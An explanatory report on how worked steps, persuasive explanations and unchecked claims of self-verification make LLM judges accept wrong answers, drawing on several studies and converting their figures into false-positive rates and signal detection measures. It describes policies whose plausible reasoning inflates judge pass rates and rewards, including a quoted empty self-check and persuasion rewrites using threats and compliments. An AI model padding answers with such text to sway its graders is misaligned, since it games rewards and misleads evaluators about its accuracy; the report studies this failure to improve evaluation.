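# How displayed derivations and claims of self-checking sway LLM judges

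## How a model judge grades an answer and how its errors are counted

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce far more answers than people can grade, so developers also use LLMs as graders, called LLM judges. Like human graders, LLM judges can overrate a wrong answer. Worked steps, formal notation or a claim that the result was double-checked may make a judge more likely to accept an answer, whether or not the steps are correct or any check took place.

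*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and studied it systematically for the first time. The best judge it tested, OpenAI's GPT-4, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. But GPT-4 also misgraded answers to elementary maths problems that it could solve on its own, because the answers it was grading misled it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CALM, a framework for measuring twelve biases of LLM judges, including a preference for longer answers, undue trust in cited authorities and a tendency to overlook fallacies.

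### What the judge receives and returns

A judge reads ordinary text consisting of an instruction, a question and one or more answers. The candidate is the answer being judged, plus any accompanying text. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one candidate and returns a score or a verdict of correct or incorrect. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a step-by-step analysis, then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two candidates and picks the better one or declares a tie. Single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when developers change the judge model. Pairwise comparison is steadier, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

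Either format can include a reference, meaning a solution that the developer already trusts. The judge then mostly has to compare the candidate answer with the reference. Without one (reference-free judging), it has to work out whether the answer is right or go by how right it looks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that reference-free judges score plausibility instead of correctness. In earlier work on maths questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 of 20 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 of 20 with a reference. The sample is tiny (ten questions, each with the two answers in both orders), but the fall from 14 to 3 is large.

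Developers also choose how much of the candidate the judge reads. Current models usually write a chain of thought, or step-by-step working, before they give the answer. In *SIGMA* (2026), a method in which a model learns from its own verdicts, the judge sees the question and the response but not the chain of thought. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, uses a separate prompt to extract only the final answer. If developers hide only the chain of thought, the judge may still see the working, since a model can repeat it in the response. A displayed derivation is any set of worked steps, sound or not, that the judge sees beside the final answer. A claim of verification is a statement such as "I verified this by substitution" with no check that the judge can inspect.

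### Where the verdicts go

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. When answers are too free-form for a simple program to check, the judge's verdicts determine the score. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that these scores are used directly in decisions about which models to release.

Judges also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model, called the policy, produces answers, receives a number (the reward) for each one, and is updated so that high-reward answers become more likely. Reinforcement learning on rewards from automatic checks or from rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, is now a standard stage of model development, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). The simplest version in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses no rubric. A judge rates each answer from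 1 to 10, and the rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the reward.

Large developers combine several grading methods. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fixed rules for answers that a program can check, a judge with a reference answer for more varied tasks, and a reward model trained on human preferences where no reference exists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the separately trained scoring model for tasks that are hard to verify and having the policy itself grade answers against rubrics. Wrongly accepting an answer distorts the score on a benchmark, while in training it makes the policy more likely to produce similar answers.

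Best-of-n sampling uses a judge but involves no training. The model generates n solutions and returns only the one the judge picks as best. The judge can pick in several ways; *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* (2026) uses a knockout tournament. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates, where a perfect choice yields a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four top marks, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. A judge that favours the most persuasive candidate could do worse than a random choice.

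### Evidence or persuasion

A derivation shown to a judge is legitimate evidence if the judge checks its steps and the verdict depends on whether they hold, but it becomes a persuasive signal if its presence alone changes the verdict.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) give an example of persuasive but faulty reasoning in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked to name the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It answered Amanda Kessel, but the right answer is Lisa Stelly. In its reasoning, the model first put the song on the wrong album, then told a coherent story about a fan with a connection to the band. The reasoning contains no actual check, only the words "Let me make sure. Yes, sure." Weak judges accepted the answer after reading this reasoning, although the album error was visible in it.

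Tu and colleagues give arguments for and against considering the working when the task is to grade the final answer. A judge that strictly followed the instruction would return the same verdict with or without the reasoning. Yet sound reasoning usually leads to a correct answer, so a judge that can assess the steps gains information from them. Faulty reasoning is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, because models trained only on final outcomes sometimes reach right answers by faulty routes, and a judge that rejects those answers makes a new error. Tu and colleagues also doubt that a judge unable to tell whether an answer is right can audit the reasoning behind it, which usually involves many intermediate steps. That doubt seems fair for obscure facts but goes too far for arithmetic, since checking a multiplication is easier than working out which multiplication the problem calls for.

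Tu and colleagues separate evidence from persuasion by holding the answer fixed and changing only the text around it. They run each judge twice on the same question and final answer, once without the reasoning and once with it, and code an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The difference, ΔJ, is 1 if the reasoning turned a rejection into an acceptance, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if the verdict stayed the same. Because the answer is the same both times, its correctness cannot explain a change in verdict.

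An average of ΔJ over all answers mixes two things, though, so it pays to split it. A judge that checks the steps should reject more of the wrong answers once it sees them, and accept more of the correct ones. A judge that responds to the mere presence of steps will accept more of both. (Signal detection theory has separate measures for leniency and for the ability to tell right from wrong, the decision criterion and discriminability.)

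CALM also requires that the alteration leave the answer's correctness unchanged but be large enough to expose a bias. Because a judge may choose differently when given the same comparison again, Ye and colleagues reran the comparisons with no alteration. On fact-based questions, ChatGPT made the same choice in 99.8% of these repeats, compared with 90.0% when another model had lengthened one of the answers without adding content. Noise therefore can't explain most of that drop.

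### Counting the errors

Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets 20 right. A judge accepts 18 of the 20 correct answers and 40 of the 80 wrong ones.

- The pass rate is the share of all answers that the judge accepts: 58 of 100, or 58%.
- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts: 40 of 80, or 50%.
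- The judge-truth gap is the pass rate minus the share of answers that are in fact correct: 58 − 20, or 38 points.

Anyone who saw only the verdicts would take the policy for nearly three times as accurate as it is. Zhou breaks the gap into its two sources:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

Here that gives 0.80 × 0.50 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.38. Wrong acceptances raise the gap and wrong rejections lower it. Since the FPR cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, which is 80 points for this policy but only 5 for one that gets 95% of its answers right. Zhou measured a real case close to this invented one, in which Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark in a format that suppressed its reasoning and got 20.9% right. Acting as its own judge, before any training on the verdicts, it accepted 71.6% of its answers, with an FPR of 65.1% and a gap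 of 51 points.

The gap can also turn negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates the accuracy of weak policies and understates that of strong ones. The two kinds of error cancel when a policy's true accuracy is FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR). That point is 75% for the paper's example judge, which accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It is 83% for the judge in this report's worked example, which would report a policy that is 95% accurate as 88% accurate.

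Subtracting the FPR from the judge's pass rate and dividing by TPR − FPR corrects the distortion. In the example, (0.58 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50) gives the true 20%. Both rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of answers with human labels, and the correction is only as accurate as those rates. If a policy starts to attach derivations that raise the judge's FPR, rates measured on its earlier answers no longer apply. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore treats sharing one calibration set across several models as needing justification.

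Collot and colleagues show that the divisor, TPR − FPR, is the factor by which a judge shrinks differences between models. When it is 0.40, a true improvement of 10 points shows up as 4 points.

Many studies summarise a judge by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the truth. Accuracy weights the two kinds of error by how common correct and wrong answers are in the sample, so when most answers are correct, a judge can gain accuracy by accepting more answers. Tu and colleagues report such a case, in which Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to 500 GSM8K questions. The counts in the table were calculated from their percentages.

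| | Final answer only | Answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 470) | 358 | 469 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 12 | 26 |
| Judge's accuracy | 75.2% | 94.6% |
| Pass rate | 74.0% | 99.0% |
| TPR | 76% | 99.8% |
| FPR | 40% | 87% |

The reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 19 points and more than doubled its FPR. The judge accepted 111 more correct answers and 14 more wrong ones, and accuracy reflects only the net gain of 97. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 94.0%. The FPR estimate is rough because it rests on 30 wrong answers, but a rise from 12 accepted to 26 is too large to dismiss. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the TPR and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The judge's balanced accuracy fell from 68% to 57%.

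Error rates are also hard to compare because studies use different denominators. Tu and colleagues report the wrong acceptances in this case as 2.4% and 5.2% of all 500 answers, not of the 30 wrong ones. Read as an FPR, 5.2% would suggest a strict judge, but that judge accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, reports false positives of roughly 60–65% for its three best judges, but as a share of the judges' errors. In the invented example, the same 40 wrong acceptances are 50% of the wrong answers, 40% of all answers and 95% of the judge's errors. CALM's robustness rate measures how often verdicts stay the same after an alteration, so it doesn't show whether a changed verdict moved towards the truth or away from it.

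## Worked steps shown beside a wrong answer

The GSM8K case above comes from a much larger experiment by Tu and colleagues, who used 500 questions from each of four sets. Natural Questions contains single-fact questions, HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, GSM8K is grade-school maths and MATH-500 is competition maths. Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. Ten judges graded the answers with and without seeing the reasoning.

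The judges were three Qwen3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion), two GLM-4 models (one of them a reasoning model), DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tu and colleagues call the last three strong and the other seven weak, based on their size and how many Natural Questions they answered correctly themselves. All ten date from 2024 and 2025.

Each judge replied with a single word. The prompt told it to write "certain" if it was sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" if it was not. The judge had no reference answer and no room to work through the problem. A rejection can therefore mean either that the judge found the answer wrong or that it could not tell, so a cautious judge looks stricter than it would if it had to choose between correct and incorrect.

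Tu and colleagues' "overconfidence" figures, which count wrong answers the judge accepted, again need converting to FPRs. They define overconfidence as a proportion of the incorrect answers, but the printed figures are shares of all answers. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the Natural Questions answers. Correct answers made up 19.6 points of that, which leaves exactly the 38.2 printed as overconfidence. Dividing 38.2 by the 76.8% of answers that were wrong gives an FPR of about 50%.

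The table shows the converted rates for eight of the judges on Natural Questions, where 384 of the 500 answers were wrong.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers accepted, answer only | Correct answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 84% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 80% | 95% | 94% |
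| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

Every weak judge accepted more wrong answers once it could read the reasoning. The rise was smallest for Qwen3-32B, which already accepted three in four wrong answers without it. Individual judges also changed their verdicts mostly in one direction. Of the 500 answers, 34.0% were wrong answers that Qwen3-8B rejected without the reasoning but accepted with it. For Claude, 0.6% changed that way, while 16.6% were wrong answers that it accepted at first but rejected after reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

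### Accuracy points both ways

The figures suggest that the strong judges became more suspicious after reading the reasoning, but not clearly better at telling right from wrong. Tu and colleagues read the results as a sign that these judges use the reasoning as evidence, and agreement with the truth did rise, from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude and from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But most of the answers were wrong, so a judge can raise its agreement by becoming stricter, and one that rejected everything would score 76.8%. Claude's FPR fell, but it also rejected 51 of the 116 correct answers, up from 11. Its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, and GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 77%. Only DeepSeek-V3.1's rose, from 73% to 76%.

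HotpotQA gives much the same result. Qwen3-8B's FPR rose from 46% to 73%, while GPT-4o's fell from 21% to 16% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 16% to 7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 also went from accepting 62% of the correct answers to accepting 32%. (The figures printed for Claude on this set contradict one another.)

On GSM8K, showing the reasoning raised accuracy instead, because 94% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B's gain was typical. With the reasoning in view, six of the seven weak judges finished between 93.8% and 95.0% accuracy, roughly what a judge would get by accepting every answer. Greater willingness to accept answers that came with reasoning therefore lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 25 points on Natural Questions and raised it by 19 on GSM8K.

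The strong judges did worse on GSM8K. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 25 of the 30 wrong answers without the reasoning and 28 with it. Claude accepted only 9 without the reasoning and 11 with it, but it also rejected many of the 470 correct answers, 161 without the reasoning and 139 with it. Claude is probably too capable to mistake a third of correct grade-school answers for wrong ones, so it more likely wrote "uncertain" because it had no room to do the arithmetic.

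MATH-500 has the same imbalance, since Qwen3-8B got 84.8% of it right. Tu and colleagues therefore built a balanced subset of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, on which a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Here the damage shows in the accuracy too:

- Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the 70 wrong answers without the reasoning and 59 with it. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 58%.
- Qwen3-14B went from 24 wrong acceptances to 61, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 56%.
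- GPT-4o went from 1 to 6, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%.

The other three judges on this subset do not fit the division into weak and strong. Llama-3.1-8B accepted slightly fewer wrong answers with the reasoning (49, down from 52) and more correct ones (68, up from 56), so the reasoning helped a weak judge. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 58 of the 70 wrong answers without the reasoning and 61 with it. Claude accepted fewer wrong answers (38, down from 49) but rejected more correct ones (15, up from 2). The weak and strong labels rest partly on factual questions, so they unsurprisingly predict little about maths, where a judge limited to a one-word verdict has no way to compute.

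### Why weak and strong judges diverge

A judge that does not know the correct answer has little basis for rejecting a coherent argument for a wrong one. Tu and colleagues point out that a chain of reasoning can stay consistent after an early mistake, so each later step looks sound to a reader who missed the mistake. In the Green Day example, a judge needs to know which album the song is on to doubt the rest of the story.

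Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, also found a strong connection between a model's ability to answer a question and its ability to grade answers to it. A judge can agree well with human graders overall and still do badly on the questions it could not answer. The researchers then gave judges reference answers of varying quality. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with human graders more closely when given good references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. This suggests that weak judges are limited more by missing knowledge than by an inability to compare two answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise reports that models that do better at a task judge it more accurately.

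The strong judges may also have used a cue unrelated to the facts. Tu and colleagues illustrate good use of reasoning with the question of when Toyota first came to the United States. Qwen3-8B answered 1958; the correct answer is 1957. Its reasoning includes the words "Hmm. Maybe the answer is 1958" and mentions that some sources might give 1957. The strong judges rejected the answer after reading this. A judge with no knowledge of Toyota could do the same, because the reasoning is hesitant and includes an alternative date.

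Tu and colleagues report only one run for each judge, at a setting that lets verdicts vary by chance. They do not report repeating unchanged inputs to measure noise, as Ye and colleagues did. GPT-4o's drop on Natural Questions from 117 wrong acceptances to 110 could easily be chance, but Qwen3-8B's rise from 191 to 329 could not.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Another test, on whether it matters who does the judging, used a sample from Natural Questions on which Qwen3-8B got 36.6% right. Acting as a separate judge of its own answers, Qwen3-8B passed 53.7% without the reasoning and 61.7% with it. The rise was 8 points, compared with 30 in the main experiment, and Tu and colleagues do not explain the difference. When Qwen3-8B answered and graded itself in one go, it passed 61.4%, almost the same as when it judged separately with the reasoning in view. So seeing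 the reasoning seems to matter more than having just written it.

Judges that read images show a similar split. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that explanations swayed open-source judges more than proprietary ones, and that two of the six proprietary judges were not misled.

### When a stronger model writes the reasoning

Tu and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers from other models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which got 46.4% of Natural Questions right. The table shows the share of wrong answers that four judges accepted before and after they saw the reasoning. Again, these rates are converted from shares of all answers.

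| Judge | Answers from Qwen3-8B | Answers from Qwen3-32B | Answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 57% → 91% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 32% → 38% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 48% → 39% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |

When shown DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, the strong judges behaved like weak ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6%, only five percentage points above what it would have scored by accepting every answer. Claude was the most resistant, but it still went from accepting one in nine wrong answers to accepting nearly two in three.

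Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when its conclusion is false. The other columns rule out some alternative explanations. DeepSeek-V3.1's mistakes were not inherently harder to catch, because all four judges rejected most of them when they saw only the answer. A judge's preference for its own writing is not the cause either, since GPT-4o accepted nearly as many as DeepSeek-V3.1 did when they saw the reasoning. Lack of knowledge cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-4o rejected 83% of these wrong answers on their own but accepted 87% after reading the argument, which means the argument reversed a correct verdict on most of them.

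Given the Toyota example, the strong judges may have rejected Qwen3-8B's answers partly because its reasoning sounded unsure. If so, more confident reasoning from a better model would remove that cue. This is only a guess, because Tu and colleagues did not compare the style of the two models' reasoning. An experiment could test it by rewriting the same faulty reasoning in a hesitant style and in a confident one.

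The Claude row also shows that a baseline can be unstable. Without any reasoning, Claude passed 43.0% of the answers from Qwen3-8B but only 11.8% of those from Qwen3-32B, although the second set contained more correct answers. Its FPR on Qwen3-32B's answers was 2%, but it also rejected 71% of the correct ones. A judge that labels nearly everything "uncertain" will have a low FPR whatever it reads, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of resistance to reasoning.

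Better reasoning also misleads judges on math problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22 of 500 GSM8K questions wrong. GPT-4o accepted 5 of those wrong answers on their own and 16 with the reasoning, while Claude accepted 3 on their own and 6 with the reasoning. These counts are small, but the effect is in the same direction as on Natural Questions. When the reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, the number GPT-4o accepted had changed by only one.

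This is the experiment's most worrying result for anyone who judges a strong model with a model of similar strength. Capable judges, which are usually recommended, did well here only when the reasoning came from a weaker model. When grading DeepSeek-V3.1, a judge that saw only the final answers would have done much better.

### Irrelevant truths and plain falsehoods

Natural reasoning differs from one answer to the next in many ways at once, so Tu and colleagues edited it to separate the effects. They used Qwen3-8B's reasoning on another Natural Questions sample, in which 44.8% of the answers were correct. At the start of the reasoning, they inserted a short passage of true statements unrelated to the question, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days and that an adult has 206 bones. They then made the statements false step by step, changing the orbit to 100 days, then the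 freezing point of water to 10 degrees, and so on. The final answer stayed the same throughout. The table shows the pass rates.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.0% | 62.8% | 74.8% | 50.6% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning, unedited | 91.0% | 87.4% | 97.2% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Four true sentences added | 61.0% | 58.0% | 92.8% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
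| One made false | 58.8% | 55.0% | 95.0% | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Two made false | 51.4% | 51.4% | 88.6% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| "Three" made false | 52.2% | 52.2% | 87.6% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| "All" made false | 47.6% | 53.2% | 95.2% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

The last two rows have quotation marks because the inserted texts, as Tu and colleagues print them, seem to be swapped. The one labelled "three" contains four false statements, and the one labelled "all" contains three. In either order, the pass rate does not fall steadily as the number of false statements increases.

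Inserting the four true sentences lowered the pass rates of both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o by 30 points. Making one of them false lowered the rate by a further 2 points for Qwen3-8B and 5 for GPT-4o. Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy drive verdicts. "Coherence" would be a better word than "fluency", because each inserted sentence is fluent but the insertion breaks the connection between the reasoning and the question.

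Qwen3-8B passed 61.0% of answers when the reasoning began with irrelevant sentences, almost the same rate as with no reasoning at all. A few stray facts were enough to cancel the gain from the reasoning. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B still accepted around nine in ten answers when the reasoning opened with the false claim that Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days. That judge seems to respond almost entirely to whether some reasoning is present.

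The strong judges reacted far more than the weak ones, and they did so by rejecting correct answers. Inserting true facts about oceans and bones cannot change whether an answer is correct. Yet with those facts inserted, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0% of the answers when 44.8% were right, so it rejected at least 98% of the correct ones. GPT-4o rejected at least 59% of them. These are the lowest shares that the pass rates allow, because Tu and colleagues report no separate figures for correct and wrong answers here. The prompt may be part of the cause, because a judge that must be "sure" can easily reject an answer that contains something odd.

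The position of the passage also mattered. Qwen3-8B passed 86.0% of the answers when the true sentences came at the end of the reasoning, compared with 61.0% when they came at the start. GPT-4o passed 39.2% and 18.4%, respectively. Tu and colleagues compare this to human readers, who tend to distrust everything after an early mistake but forgive one at the end.

The edits don't show whether judges notice an error that matters. All the false statements were irrelevant to the question and blatant enough that a judge could spot them without following the argument. A wrong derivation usually has a less visible flaw, such as one plausible but false premise or one slip in the algebra, in otherwise coherent text. Strong judges penalize reasoning that looks broken, but finding the step that breaks it is a different skill. That would also explain the results with DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, whose reasoning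 presumably contained nothing that looked odd to the judges.

### Wrong acceptances with the answer key in hand

The judges in those experiments had to decide for themselves whether an answer was right. *SLMJury* gave an easier task to sixteen small models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and a student model's worked solution, with instructions to compare the final answers and ignore the reasoning steps. Two student models, one strong and one weaker, supplied 64,824 solutions to problems in maths, science and general reasoning.

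Wrong acceptances made up 60–65% of the errors by the best judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, giving one-word verdicts). Phi-4 misjudged 10.45% of all solutions, so it wrongly accepted between 6.3% and 6.8% of them. Judging by the students' own scores, about 32% of the solutions were wrong. Phi-4 therefore accepted about one in five wrong solutions, a rough false positive rate of 20%, and rejected about one in eighteen correct ones.

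That estimate may be too high. A program decided which solutions were correct by extracting the student's final answer and matching it to the key. The best judges, despite their quite different designs, all scored close to 88% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science benchmark, and close to 80% on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest ending to a passage. Judges should score higher on a task that only requires comparing two letters. If the program sometimes extracted the wrong letter from a correct solution, a judge that rightly accepted the solution would be counted as wrongly accepting it.

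*SLMJury* also describes how the steps mislead a judge that ignores the instruction to skip them. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it could reason before its verdict. Its errors clustered on solutions with partly sound steps and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the student's working and ended up agreeing with it, which *SLMJury* calls reasoning sycophancy. The paper gives no counts for this, so it is better evidence that the failure happens than of how often.

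The gap between weak and strong judges returns when the instructions encourage leniency. One prompt told the judge to act as a supportive teacher who gives partial credit and does not heavily penalise minor errors. Under this prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began to accept wrong solutions that came with plausible reasoning. Qwen3-14B's accuracy changed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

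Faulty reasoning from one judge can also mislead another. *SLMJury* had three copies of Qwen3-4B debate their verdicts, each reading the others' arguments and then revising its own. In 35–40% of the cases where the copies initially disagreed, a copy with the right verdict abandoned it after reading its peers' faulty reasoning. After debate the group's accuracy was 87.0%, slightly below the 87.8% that Qwen3-4B reached alone.

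## Whether explanations inform the judge or make it more lenient

Accuracy alone cannot show whether an explanation made a judge more discerning or only more lenient. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, measures discernment and leniency separately.

### Leniency and discernment as separate numbers

Signal detection theory assumes that the judge forms an impression of how right each answer looks and accepts every answer above some cut-off. Correct answers look more right on average, but some wrong answers look more right than some correct ones. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. Moving the cut-off changes how many answers the judge accepts,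 but not how well it can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Both numbers are calculated from two rejection rates. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, or 1 − FPR. The incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of correct answers it rejects, or 1 − TPR.

d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

Here z is the standard normal quantile function, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge that rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of correct ones has a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. A judge that rejects 50% of wrong answers and 2% of correct ones also has a d' of about 2, but its c is about −1, so it tells wrong answers from correct ones about as well but is much more lenient. A judge that rejects both kinds of answer at the same rate has a d' of 0.

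The formulas also apply to Tu and colleagues' results on Natural Questions, using the rates in the earlier table for answers and reasoning written by Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | d', answer only | d', with reasoning | c, answer only | c, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

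None of the four judges became more discerning. The small differences in d' could be noise, since only 116 of the answers were correct, but the shifts in c for Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude are too large to be noise.

### Fixed answers, varied explanations

Cai and colleagues designed their benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), to measure these shifts. It tests multimodal judges on questions about medical images, about charts, and about pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. In the main set, GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Each of 14 judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two "incorrect" verdicts count as rejections.

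Only the text accompanying the image, question and answer changed. GPT-5.4 mini wrote nearly all of this text, in passages of 80 to 100 words. One version was the chain of thought the model produced along with the answer, and another was a plain justification written afterwards. For the persuasive version, the model rewrote the chain of thought using 41 techniques, including compliments, threats and expert endorsement. The table gives the mean rejection rates over the 14 judges, with d' and c calculated from those means.

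| Text beside the answer | CRR | IRR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Explanation from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

With a chain of thought, the judge becomes much more lenient but barely more discerning. Without an explanation, z(0.424) is −0.19 and z(0.233) is −0.73. Their difference gives a sensitivity (d') of 0.54, and half their sum gives a criterion (c) of −0.46. With a chain of thought, the z values are about −0.57 and −1.19, so d' is about 0.63 and c about −0.88.

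Rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with a plain justification, 13.8 with a chain of thought and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion, so ordinary explanations lowered it about as much as text written to persuade. Rejection of correct answers fell by nearly as much, 10.7 to 11.6 points.

Cai and colleagues calculate d' and c for each judge and then average, so their figures differ slightly from those in the table. For the chain of thought, they report a change in c of −0.45 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.36) and a change in d' of +0.09 (−0.10 to +0.31). The judges clearly became more lenient, but the interval for d' is wide enough that a modest gain in discernment remains possible.

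Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. For one judge, Gemma 3-27B, accuracy even rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points while its CRR fell by 8.3 to 10.4. The gap between the share of answers the judges pass and the share that are correct is more revealing. GPT-5.4 mini got 47% of the main set right, but at their mean rates the judges would pass 66% of its bare answers and 79% of the same answers with a chain of thought, so the gap grows from about 20 points to 33.

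Explanations also overturned confident verdicts. When judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, adding a plausible one led them to accept it 36–39% of the time and to call it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. Some verdicts would change on a second reading anyway, but with empty text judges accepted only 10% of these answers.

The shift also appeared on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, where the judges were much better at the task. The 12 judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers unaided and 57.5% when shown a plain justification written by Grok 4.6. Their rejection of correct answers fell from 13.7% to 4.0%. By the same arithmetic, d' went from about 1.7 to 1.9 and c from −0.24 to −0.78. The explanations may have helped the judges a little, but the judges still accepted many more wrong answers.

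Cai and colleagues also tested merging the answer and its explanation into one open-ended response, which is closer to how models usually write. On a scale from 0 to 1, explanations raised the mean rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 in the merged format, compared with about 0.14 in the main format.

### What in the text moves the judge

The last two rows of the table are controls. The empty explanation was a fixed passage about examining the image carefully and weighing the relevant details, with nothing specific to the question. It made the judges slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08. The mismatched explanation was a chain of thought taken from another question in the same field. It moved all 14 judges towards rejection, raising c by an average of 0.95.

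So explanatory text makes these judges lenient only if it supports the particular answer. The controls are not perfect, however. The empty passage ends by expressing only "moderate confidence", which could encourage judges to reject the answer, and a judge that reads an argument about a different chart has good reason to suspect the answer beside it. When Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant facts into reasoning, strong judges similarly rejected both correct and wrong answers.

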